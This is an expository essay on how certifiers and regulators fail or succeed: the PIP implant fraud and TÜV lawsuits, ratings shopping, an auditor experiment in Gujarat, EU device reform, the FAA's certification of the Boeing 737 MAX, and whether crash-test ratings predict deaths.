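An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants, including about 30,000 in France. A British government review in 2012 concluded that the implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence that the gel caused cancer.

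Surgeons took years to raise the alarm, partly because implants of every brand sometimes rupture. Suppose that 5% of ordinary implants and 10% of PIP's rupture within five years, and that a surgeon has given PIP implants to 50 women. She should expect about five ruptures. But even with ordinary implants, she would have about a one in ten chance of seeing five or more, so she could easily attribute them to bad luck. Together, though, the surgeons' scattered observations gave the agency its reason to inspect, and its legal power to enter the factory allowed it to find the cause.

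### What the courts said about the certifier's duties

Because PIP was insolvent, patients sued TÜV. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) concerned Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud was discovered in France. She claimed €40,000, arguing that TÜV would have detected the fraud if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

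A German court rejected her claim in 2013, and an appeal court agreed (CMS, 2017). Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU court what the law required of a notified body. The EU court answered that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties.

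The EU court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients. But it left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from those bodies, as Palmer and Campbell point out in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). Schmitt lost in Germany later that year.

A French court in Toulon ruled against TÜV in November 2013. An appeal court reversed that judgment in July 2015 and dismissed the claims of foreign distributors and more than 3,000 other people (Yeo, 2015, *TÜV Rheinland's legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector*). France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV had been negligent. The litigation continued afterwards.

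Under the EU court's interpretation of the old law, a certifier had to act on suspicion but did not have to take the steps most likely to make it suspicious. *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017), by barristers at Brick Court Chambers, describes the judgment as offering notified bodies some comfort. The judgment could also reassure a certifier that wanted to avoid offending its customers.

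TÜV maintained, correctly, that PIP had deceived it. TÜV remains one of the world's largest certifiers after the scandal, which is some evidence against Klein's claim that reputation keeps certifiers honest.

### Why complexity makes the conflict worse

PIP got its certificate by hiding what it did from a certifier that inspected too little. But when manufacturers choose their certifiers, approval can mislead even if nobody lies and every certifier works carefully.

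*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) showed how this could happen with financial products. A bank that wants to sell a bundle of mortgages can ask several agencies to rate it and publish only the best rating. Each agency's estimate is honest and right on average. Ratings of a simple product are all about the same, so the bank gains little by choosing among them. Ratings of a complex product differ more, and the best one may be much too high.

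Suppose three laboratories score a kettle and an implant out of 100, and that both products deserve 70. The laboratories' errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 point for the kettle and 10 for the implant. On average, the best of three such scores exceeds the true value by 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, standard deviations. The maker of the kettle can therefore expect to publish a score of 70.9, and the maker of the implant 78.5. More laboratories make the overstatement larger:

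| Scores the maker collects | Average overstatement, in standard deviations | Kettle's published score | Implant's published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 70.9 | 78.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 71.2 | 81.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 71.5 | 85.4 |

The effect can be even larger when products must reach a pass mark. If that mark is 75, the kettle would almost never pass. One laboratory would wrongly pass the implant 31% of the time, and at least one of three would do so 67% of the time.

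Buyers could allow for the exaggeration if they knew how many scores the maker had collected and how much such scores usually vary, but they rarely know either.

This model helps explain why ratings of American mortgage securities went so wrong when they did. Issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, and for a long time this seemed to do little harm. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that issuers had little incentive to shop around until the products became complex enough for honest raters to disagree. Some of the inflated ratings probably had other causes, such as agencies knowingly pleasing their customers.

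In the model, competition between raters also makes the bias worse, because issuers have more ratings to choose from. This is a reason to doubt that competition would keep certifiers honest. Having investors order the ratings would remove the bias, but Skreta and Veldkamp warn that the market for information could then collapse. Each investor, like each robotaxi passenger, may prefer to let somebody else pay.

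Medical devices fit the model only partly. An implant maker needs a certificate rather than a high score, and EU law forbids it to apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. It can still ask around before applying and choose the most accommodating body. In 2012 undercover reporters from the medical journal BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* offered notified bodies a fictitious artificial hip, modelled on one its maker had recalled, and found some willing to help. The European Commission also concluded in its evaluation of the current rules that notified bodies apply them inconsistently, and such inconsistency makes shopping around worthwhile.

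### The experiment in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested whether these auditors would be more honest if factories did not choose or pay them.

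The experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the usual system mostly reported what the factories wanted. They found only 7% of plants above the legal limit for soot and dust, while independent measurements showed that 59% were. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

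Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the heaviest polluters. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make an average plant cleaner than about 58% of plants under the usual system.

Because the experiment assigned plants at random, it is much stronger evidence than a single scandal that the way auditors are hired and paid affects what they report. But it changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the random assignment of auditors, the fee and the repeated measurements each contributed to the improvement.

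Repeat measurements would be easy to adopt in a case like PIP's, since a second laboratory can analyse gel from the same batch. They would work less well for a new heart valve, where the notified body must judge whether a clinical study is convincing. Two honest experts may disagree about that, so a supervisor couldn't tell from their disagreement whether either was careless. Random assignment may therefore matter more for complex products, because it stops the maker from choosing the expert who is easiest to convince.

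### Stricter rules after PIP

The EU tightened its rules in stages. In 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years, and it began sending experts from several countries to help assess the notified bodies.

A new law, the Medical Devices Regulation, took effect in May 2021. It requires auditors to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of devices during the visit. PIP used industrial silicone for about nine years, so under this rule it would have had at least one such visit in that time. The law also requires stronger clinical evidence from manufacturers and has independent expert panels review the notified body's assessment of certain high-risk devices.

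Under the new law, manufacturers still chose and paid their certifiers. Dagmar Roth-Behrendt, a German member of the European Parliament, had been steering a proposal for central approval of high-risk devices, but the health committee was split over it, as Citeline's *EU Parliament's Public Health Committee Debates Device Reform Proposal* reports. A public authority would not have needed to win customers, as certifiers do, but its reviewers would not necessarily have been independent of the industry, since a regulator may still rely on manufacturers' employees for some of its checks.

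### Complaints of delay and the 2025 proposal

Few notified bodies had qualified under the new law when it took effect, and many existing devices needed recertification. The EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, to prevent shortages. Elaine Gemmell, who handles regulatory affairs at the Scottish organisation InnoScot Health, describes backlogs, unpredictable delays and high costs (Gemmell (2026), in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*). The Commission's evaluation found that the stricter rules had made devices safer but reduced the supply of some innovative and specialised ones. When a patient cannot get a device because its maker has given up on certification, that is also a false rejection, even if no certifier refused it.

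In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the law. The main changes to certification would be these:

| Current law | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|
| Certificates last at most five years | No fixed limit, with periodic reviews according to risk |
| Surprise visits to every manufacturer | Surprise visits only "for cause", meaning when there is a reason for one |
| Routine checks of sample files for medium-risk devices | No systematic checks of these files after certification |
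| Full reassessment of each notified body every five years | Monitoring by joint national and EU teams at least every two years |

The Commission estimated that its measures would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not do a formal impact assessment, which it considered unnecessary for simplifications that left the law's objectives unchanged. That reasoning is weak, because a law can keep its objectives and still become less effective at achieving them.

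The manufacturers' association, MedTech Europe (2026), supports the change and argues that dropping routine checks would free auditors to concentrate on companies with poor records and on signs of danger from devices in use. The notified bodies' association, Team-NB (2026), also wants surveillance to depend on risk and on each manufacturer's history, but it asks for a definition of "for cause". GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), which represents German social insurers, warns that the proposal would change more than three-quarters of the law's articles and could have far-reaching effects on patient safety.

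Businesses and their associations sent 260 of the 427 submissions the Commission received before drafting the proposal, while consumer organisations sent one. Lee described the same imbalance in American rule-making. The complaints may still be right, and the European Parliament and several national governments had also asked for reform.

Concentrating on companies with poor records makes sense when the records are reliable, but PIP's looked good because PIP falsified them. A surprise visit "for cause" would have come only after somebody became suspicious, which is close to what the EU court said the old law required. A company also has less reason to fear a surprise visit if it knows a clean record will prevent one. The EU could probably keep most of the proposed savings and still choose a few manufacturers at random each year for a surprise visit and a laboratory test.

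The proposal does more to change the certifiers' own incentives. More frequent monitoring would make leniency riskier for them, and the Commission would gain the power to set their fees, as the researchers did in Gujarat, but manufacturers would still choose their certifiers.

The European Parliament's health committee has taken a position on the reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December 2026. Parliament and the national governments must agree on a text before the changes can become law.

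## The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that depended on the maker's engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a government agency, must approve every new American airliner design in a process called type certification. An American aircraft maker therefore cannot choose a lenient certifier, as an implant maker in Europe can. But the manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking on the agency's behalf.

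In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), John Downer argues that the FAA has little choice but to rely on the maker's engineers, because hardly anyone outside the company knows an aircraft well enough to judge it. He quotes an FAA official who told a safety conference in 1990 that the agency "does not and cannot serve as a guarantor of aviation safety".

### Firing birds into an engine

Downer's main example is the bird-strike test. Aircraft engines sometimes suck in birds, so testers run a new engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. Engines are too expensive to destroy many of them, so each test has to recreate the worst likely collision, and somebody has to decide what that is.

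The birds must hit the engine where it is most vulnerable. On most modern engines that is the front edge of a fan blade, but a heavier or faster bird may do more damage at the blade's root. The FAA sets the test speed at 200 knots (about 370 km/h), roughly the speed of an airliner taking off or landing. Critics wanted 250 knots, the speed limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA answered that 200 knots is the harsher test because the blade then takes the largest slice of the bird at the worst angle, but the pilots' union doubted that anyone had proved this.

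The bird's speed is only one setting in one test of a single part of the aircraft, yet settling it takes engineers, materials scientists, statisticians and ornithologists, and their answer is still a judgement rather than a measurement.

### Tacit knowledge and designees

Such judgements depend on what sociologists call *tacit knowledge*, which people gain by working closely with something and cannot fully write down. An engineer who has spent fifteen years on flight controls may sense which assumption in a test plan is weak without being able to state a rule for spotting it. Hayek thought the "man on the spot" had knowledge that no central office could collect. In aviation, that person works for the manufacturer and is often also the leading expert.

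The FAA therefore uses *designees*, employees of the manufacturer whom it authorises to check compliance on its behalf. Congress first allowed the practice in the 1920s. Designees usually have 15 to 20 years' experience, and the manufacturer pays them. In principle they handle routine checks while the FAA sets the standards, designs the tests and makes the final decision.

Downer shows that practice had moved far from this by the early 1990s. In March 1980 the FAA had about three designees for every member of its certification staff. By 1992 it had eleven, because the number of designees had grown by 330% and the staff by only 31%. A 1989 internal review of Boeing's 747-400 airliner found that the FAA had delegated an estimated 75 to 95% of test plans in the branches responsible for the aircraft's advanced computer systems. Branches that dealt with matters the agency's staff understood better,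 such as the aircraft's structure, delegated less.

In Downer's account, the FAA is left to assess the people who build aircraft instead of the aircraft, which he calls "second-order" regulation. FAA staff choose and train the designees, though the manufacturer usually nominates them. FAA staff also talk to engineers constantly, so they learn who is careful, who puts their career first, and which systems worry their colleagues. Because the FAA hears what experts think of one another, it is much better placed to judge them than Goldman's novice, who had to choose between experts with little evidence.

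The obvious objection to designees is that they answer to both the regulator and the manufacturer that employs them. Several official inquiries dismissed this objection on the grounds that nobody wants safe aircraft more than the company that sells them. The history of the DC-10 supports their argument. After a string of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy it, few bought its successor, and its maker, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds the argument credible but incomplete. If self-interest were enough to make aircraft safe, certification would be unnecessary. A manufacturer whose future depends on a new design is under pressure to finish it, and an engineer who helped build a system is not its most impartial judge.

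He also notes that insiders can share a blind spot. The FAA and the industry define a safe aircraft as one that does not crash. Campaigners who want smoke hoods or backward-facing seats, which would help people survive a crash, have struggled to get a hearing.

### What MCAS did

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new fuel-efficient Airbus, the A320neo. The MAX was the latest version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967, and Boeing wanted 737 pilots to fly it without training in a simulator. But the MAX had larger engines in a different position, which tended to push its nose too high in some conditions.

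Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose rose too high, MCAS pushed it back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push the nose down in level flight, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. In its review after the crashes, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

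### How Boeing classified the hazard

FAA guidance sorts failures by how much harm they would do and allows the less harmful ones to happen more often. The last column applies those limits to a fleet of roughly 350 airliners, which together fly a million hours a year.

| Class of failure | Typical consequence | Highest acceptable rate, per flight hour | In a million flight hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
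| Major | More work for the pilots, smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a year |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 years |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 years |

The rules also say that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", so it could let the software depend on one sensor.

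That classification assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Federal guidelines allowed them four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Four designees knew about the session. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing had no legal duty to do so.

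One slow reaction was a reason to test more pilots before relying on the four-second figure, even though it did not prove that most pilots would be slow. Ideally, the tests would have used ordinary airline crews with several alarms sounding.

### What the FAA learned as the design changed

In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact", so the employees decided to present it as an addition to an existing system, and a designee agreed.

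In 2015 a designee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a designee asked how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. These two faults later brought the aircraft down. Both questions stayed inside Boeing, and neither led to an adequate change in the design.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a version that could also act at low speed, with more power to move the stabiliser. Hours later, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

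The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments to match the new design. The documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a whole, so an FAA engineer who read them carefully would still have had to piece together a description of the system.

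### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX left Bali for Jakarta with a replacement sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, worked out what was happening and told them to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. In the maintenance log, the captain recorded several warnings but did not mention the stabiliser's movement or the use of the switches.

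The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft without this information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving false readings just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 on board. By then the FAA had told airlines about the two switches. The pilots used them, but could not move the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying. MCAS activated again after they restored power.

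One faulty sensor could put the aircraft into a dive, and poor maintenance does not explain that weakness, though it may explain why Lion Air's sensor was faulty. The airline had a poor safety record, and investigators found that photographs meant to document the sensor's installation showed a different aircraft. Some commentators blamed the airlines and their pilots, but both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours.

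### The case that pressure and concealment defeated a sound system

One reading of these events is that delegation is unavoidable, and that it failed here because Boeing pressured its designees and kept information from the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives this view some support, noting that most aviation authorities delegate and that extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the authority stays closely enough involved.

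There is good evidence that Boeing's designees worked under pressure. Boeing surveyed them in 2016, while the FAA was certifying the MAX. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. There is also evidence of concealment besides the 2013 minutes. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

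The silence of the four designees who knew about the simulator session also fits this reading. If each had independently had a 50% chance of telling the FAA, all four would have stayed silent only about 6% of the time. But they shared an employer and a schedule, so their decisions were not independent. Some may also have thought the result unimportant or assumed that the FAA already knew.

This is a serious problem for second-order regulation. Downer expected that the FAA would probably hear if important people in a company had significant doubts about a design. Some important people at Boeing had such doubts, but the FAA did not hear about them.

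A change in the system may have made this more likely. In the arrangement Downer described, designees dealt directly with FAA engineers. In 2009 the FAA gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company selected and managed its designees. The FAA then had less contact with the people whose character it was supposed to judge. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended giving designees open lines of communication to FAA engineers, without fear of punishment.

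### The case that the FAA gave away what it could have kept

On the other reading, the agency deserves more of the blame. According to Insurance Journal's (2020) summary of a review by the transport department's inspector general, the FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated final approval to Boeing. The FAA's certification engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash, when some of them first saw how the whole system worked.

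FAA engineers could study MCAS in late 2018, so they could have understood it in 2016. The crucial question, what would happen if the one sensor failed, also required little tacit knowledge. Any competent engineer could have asked it, whereas deciding where a bird should hit a fan blade takes years of familiarity with engines.

The FAA also yielded to Boeing after its own experts had reached a view. The House committee describes a dispute over lightning protection on another Boeing airliner, the 787, in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical specialists. Delegation cannot explain that decision, because the FAA's own managers made it. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff from 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% believed it would not act on safety concerns.

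The FAA's defenders can reply that the agency did not know what it was delegating. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) reports that the inspector general concluded Boeing had not told the FAA the scope of its changes to MCAS or how they might affect safety. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees, as World of Aviation reports, and some of its engineers had little experience with the technology they were checking. Robotaxi regulators also depend on what companies tell them, as they found when Cruise reported a crash in 2023.

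But the FAA had chosen to rely on Boeing to flag what mattered. If the FAA had kept final approval of MCAS, Boeing would have had to explain the finished system to engineers whose pay and careers did not depend on the company. Those engineers might still have missed the danger, particularly if Boeing had described MCAS as a minor addition, but they would have had a reason to ask about the system.

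Pressure and concealment therefore explain much of why the FAA knew so little, but the second reading is a better guide to what the agency should have done differently. It could let designees run thousands of tests and still decide for itself whether a system could crash the aircraft, what would happen if each sensor failed, and how quickly pilots would react. This takes more staff and time, so some applications will wait longer.

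The certification rules themselves had a weakness. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. When a company modifies an old design, it generally has to meet the latest standards only for the parts that have changed and those the changes affect. This rule worked well for single changes, but it did not make anyone responsible for examining how all the changes worked together. Two of the audit's 14 recommendations remain open, including one to update this rule.

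### What kept flying safe

Airlines had become very safe during the decades when the FAA delegated so much. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide five-year average at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the American death rate per passenger fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. In 2017, scheduled airlines carried 4.1 billion passengers worldwide, and about 50 of them died in accidents.

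This record shows that air travel can be very safe when the regulator delegates heavily, but it is weaker evidence that delegation works well. Downer cites figures for 163 major accidents between 1982 and 1991. Investigators identified the cause of 120, and attributed 71.7% of those to human error and only 12.5% to the aircraft's design or systems. Much of the later improvement in safety may therefore have come from better training and procedures, which have little to do with who approves the design.

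The aviation industry also learns unusually well from its failures. After a crash, investigators recover the flight recorders and wreckage and publish their findings for every airline and manufacturer to use. In the United States, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), does this work. It cannot certify aircraft, so it has no approval of its own to defend.

Crash investigators can find a problem without a long wait for accident statistics. Suppose the MAX had made a million flights by March 2019, which is probably too many. An ordinary airliner would have had about a one in three chance of at least one fatal crash in that many flights, so the Lion Air crash alone was weak statistical evidence against the design. The chance of two or more fatal crashes would have been only 6%. But investigators could learn from the first aircraft's recorder without a second crash,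 and within nine days of the accident the FAA had issued an emergency order with instructions for crews in case the stabiliser moved by itself.

Pilots' reports of incidents can give an even earlier warning, because near misses are more common than crashes. In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain, but the warning had not spread beyond their company. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. Its staff remove names from the reports, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

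This is dispersed knowledge of the kind Hayek described, but a central office had to collect it, and people would share it only after a promise from the regulator. On the flight from Bali, the pilot in the spare seat found the remedy, but because the report was incomplete, the crew who needed it the next morning never heard of it.

Airlines are also far better informed buyers than passengers, because they employ engineers and test pilots, and they lose business if their aircraft crash. But Boeing had not told them or their pilots about MCAS, and the airlines too had reason to avoid expensive training. In 2017 Lion Air asked about simulator training for the MAX, and Boeing talked it out of the idea.

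The investigators' early findings did not prevent the second crash either. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software that it aimed to finish by 12 April 2019. The Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed 33 days before that date.

Foreign authorities had largely relied on the FAA's original approval of the MAX, so their own approvals added little independent judgment of its safety. After the second crash they judged for themselves, and China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the FAA did, which made passengers safer.

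### The 2020 law and what came after

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compared both sensors and could no longer activate repeatedly, and pilots had to train for it in a simulator. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that during the FAA's review, Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure, which had originally been misjudged.

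In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve individual designees, and it can fine supervisors who interfere with their work. It must also examine new safety-critical features before it delegates decisions about them. If the law had applied in 2016, Boeing would have had to disclose the redesign of MCAS, and the FAA could not have let Boeing approve it without examining it first.

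The FAA has since kept more of the certification work. When it certified the MAX 7, the smallest version, in August 2026 after almost a decade, the FAA (2026) said its staff had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. The largest version, the MAX 10, followed in October. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as the first airliner to meet the law's full requirements. The MAX 10 has an improved angle-of-attack system, and Boeing's older MAX aircraft must have similar protection by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

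The next serious accident resulted from a manufacturing error rather than a design flaw. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in mid-air. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing workers had removed the panel to allow a repair and that four bolts were missing when the aircraft left the factory. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts. The FAA limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month and raised the limit to 42 in 2025.

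The FAA was also deciding how much authority to return to Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates. As Airways explains, each certificate covers one finished aircraft, not the design. It confirms that the factory has built the aircraft properly. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would let its inspectors spend more time watching production.

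*FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks for eight months, and that the FAA saw comparable production quality in both sets of weeks. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft again. Comparing alternate weeks was a sensible test, and better than relying on Boeing's assurances. But Boeing's staff knew whose week it was and that the FAA was comparing the results, so they had good reason to be careful. The FAA could check whether that care lasts by repeating the comparison in a few randomly chosen weeks, without telling Boeing in advance.

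Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that the inspector general has opened a new audit of the FAA's oversight of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. The audit became public in November.

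## Crash-test ratings for ordinary cars, and a driving test for driverless ones

No American agency approves a car's design before sale the way the FAA approves an airliner's. Carmakers themselves declare that their cars meet the legal standards. A buyer comparing how well two legal cars would protect her in a crash has to rely on published ratings. A carmaker may sell a car no matter how badly it scores.

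The government's ratings come from the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, began with cars of the 1979 model year. In the original test, engineers ran a car into a barrier with belted dummies in the front seats. The car was going 35 mph, 5 mph faster than in the crash test in the legal standard. Crash energy rises with the square of the speed, so the car had to absorb 36% more energy. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program* describes ratings from one to five stars. The law requires carmakers to show these ratings on a label on every new car, but it doesn't set a minimum rating.

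Insurers fund a second set of tests, for much the same reason they once funded Underwriters Laboratories. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. According to Kelley Blue Book, IIHS tests tend to be tougher than the government's because the institute can change its criteria more easily, whereas NHTSA has to follow a long policy process and hear from the industry.

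Consumer Reports combines IIHS results with its own assessments of braking, handling and controls, according to Quartz. The two organisations also recommend cars for teenagers. To appear on the used-car list in IIHS's *Safe vehicles for teens*, a car needs a good rating in one of the institute's frontal crash tests and at least average scores from Consumer Reports for braking and handling. According to RAC's *What is Euro NCAP?*, Euro NCAP, Europe's programme, is voluntary and not-for-profit and dates from 1996.

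### Do drivers of better-rated cars die less often?

A car model's death rate depends heavily on who drives it, so comparing death rates is not a good way to tell how well each model protects its driver. A fast car that appeals to young men may have a high death rate even if it protects its driver well.

Kahane (1994), in a report for NHTSA, avoided most of this problem by studying head-on collisions between two cars. Both drivers are in the same crash, and how carefully each had been driving makes little difference once they hit each other. Kahane found 396 collisions in which at least one driver died, both drivers wore seat belts, and both cars matched models that NCAP had tested. He then used the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex to calculate how many deaths to expect.

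In 125 of these collisions, one car had scored worse than the other on the force to the dummy's chest. In the worse-scoring cars 80 drivers died, although Kahane's formula predicted only 68.2. In the better-scoring cars 74 died, against a prediction of 77.6. The relative risk in the better cars was therefore

(74 / 80) ÷ (77.6 / 68.2) = 0.81,

or 19% lower. When Kahane combined the scores for the head, chest and thighs, the difference was 20% to 25%. He warned that this was an average, so a particular model with a better score might still be the more dangerous one.

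Researchers have since examined other tests. *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) studied cars struck on the driver's side. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) studied frontal crashes. Both papers divided the number of drivers killed by the number involved in crashes, and adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. In Sweden, *Developments in car crash safety* (Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues) used hospital records and police reports of about 200,000 two-car crashes.

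| Study | Rating | Comparison | Difference in risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahane | NCAP frontal test | good and poor combined scores | 20–25% lower |
| Teoh and Lund | IIHS side test | good and poor | 70% lower |
| Teoh and Monfort | IIHS small overlap test | good and poor | 12% lower |
| Kullgren and colleagues | Euro NCAP stars | five stars and two stars | 40% lower (margin of 16 points either way) |

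Teoh and Lund looked only at crashes like the one in the test, which partly explains their large figure. They also included only cars with standard side airbags, so the gap does not simply reflect which cars had them. The small overlap test imitates a crash in which only the front corner of the car hits something. Federal records do not identify such crashes, so Teoh and Monfort had to include every kind of frontal crash. An earlier IIHS study found that corner crashes made up about a quarter of serious frontal crashes. If better designs help only in that quarter, a 12% overall reduction in deaths means that these designs cut deaths in corner crashes by nearly half.

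IIHS and NHTSA staff did much of this research on their own tests, but David Harless and George Hoffer, economists at Virginia Commonwealth University, studied the tests independently. They compared vehicles from the same product line that NHTSA or IIHS had tested more than once, because such vehicles probably attract similar drivers. *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007) reports that both organisations' ratings generally matched the death rates for cars from the 1987 to 2001 model years, but not for trucks. Trucks with the worst rating had lower driver death rates, on average, than trucks with the best.

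The sample of trucks with IIHS ratings was small, and trucks of that period were prone to rolling over, which a frontal test does not measure. Even so, someone buying a pickup in 2001 would have learned little from its frontal rating. Well-rated vehicles also tend to be newer, so some of the apparent benefit of a good rating may come from other improvements. The evidence justifies choosing the better-rated of two similar cars, but not treating a percentage in the table as the effect of the rating alone.

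### Makers strengthen what the testers measure

About 10% of the vehicles that IIHS first put through the small overlap test in 2012 were rated good, and 40% were rated poor. By 2023 virtually every vehicle it tested was rated good, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Kahane had found a similar change in the early years of NCAP. About half the cars from 1979–82 had a poor combined score, but only 9% of those from 1987–91 did, and the risk of death in head-on collisions fell by 24% between the two groups. He could not tell how much of that fall was due to NCAP.

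In some recent cases, the cause is clearer. The Nissan Kicks, a small SUV redesigned for 2025, earned a poor rating in a test that emphasises back-seat protection. IIHS (2026) reports that Nissan then changed the rear seat belts, and that vehicles built after June 2026 earn a good rating. Emily Thomas, who manages car safety at Consumer Reports, says makers usually respond to tougher tests "by building cars that can ace them".

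The small overlap test also showed how narrow such a response can be. IIHS had tested only the driver's side, because every car has a driver but many have no passenger. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings. One would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that the barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's. On the Nissan Rogue, the pillar holding the door hinges tore off.

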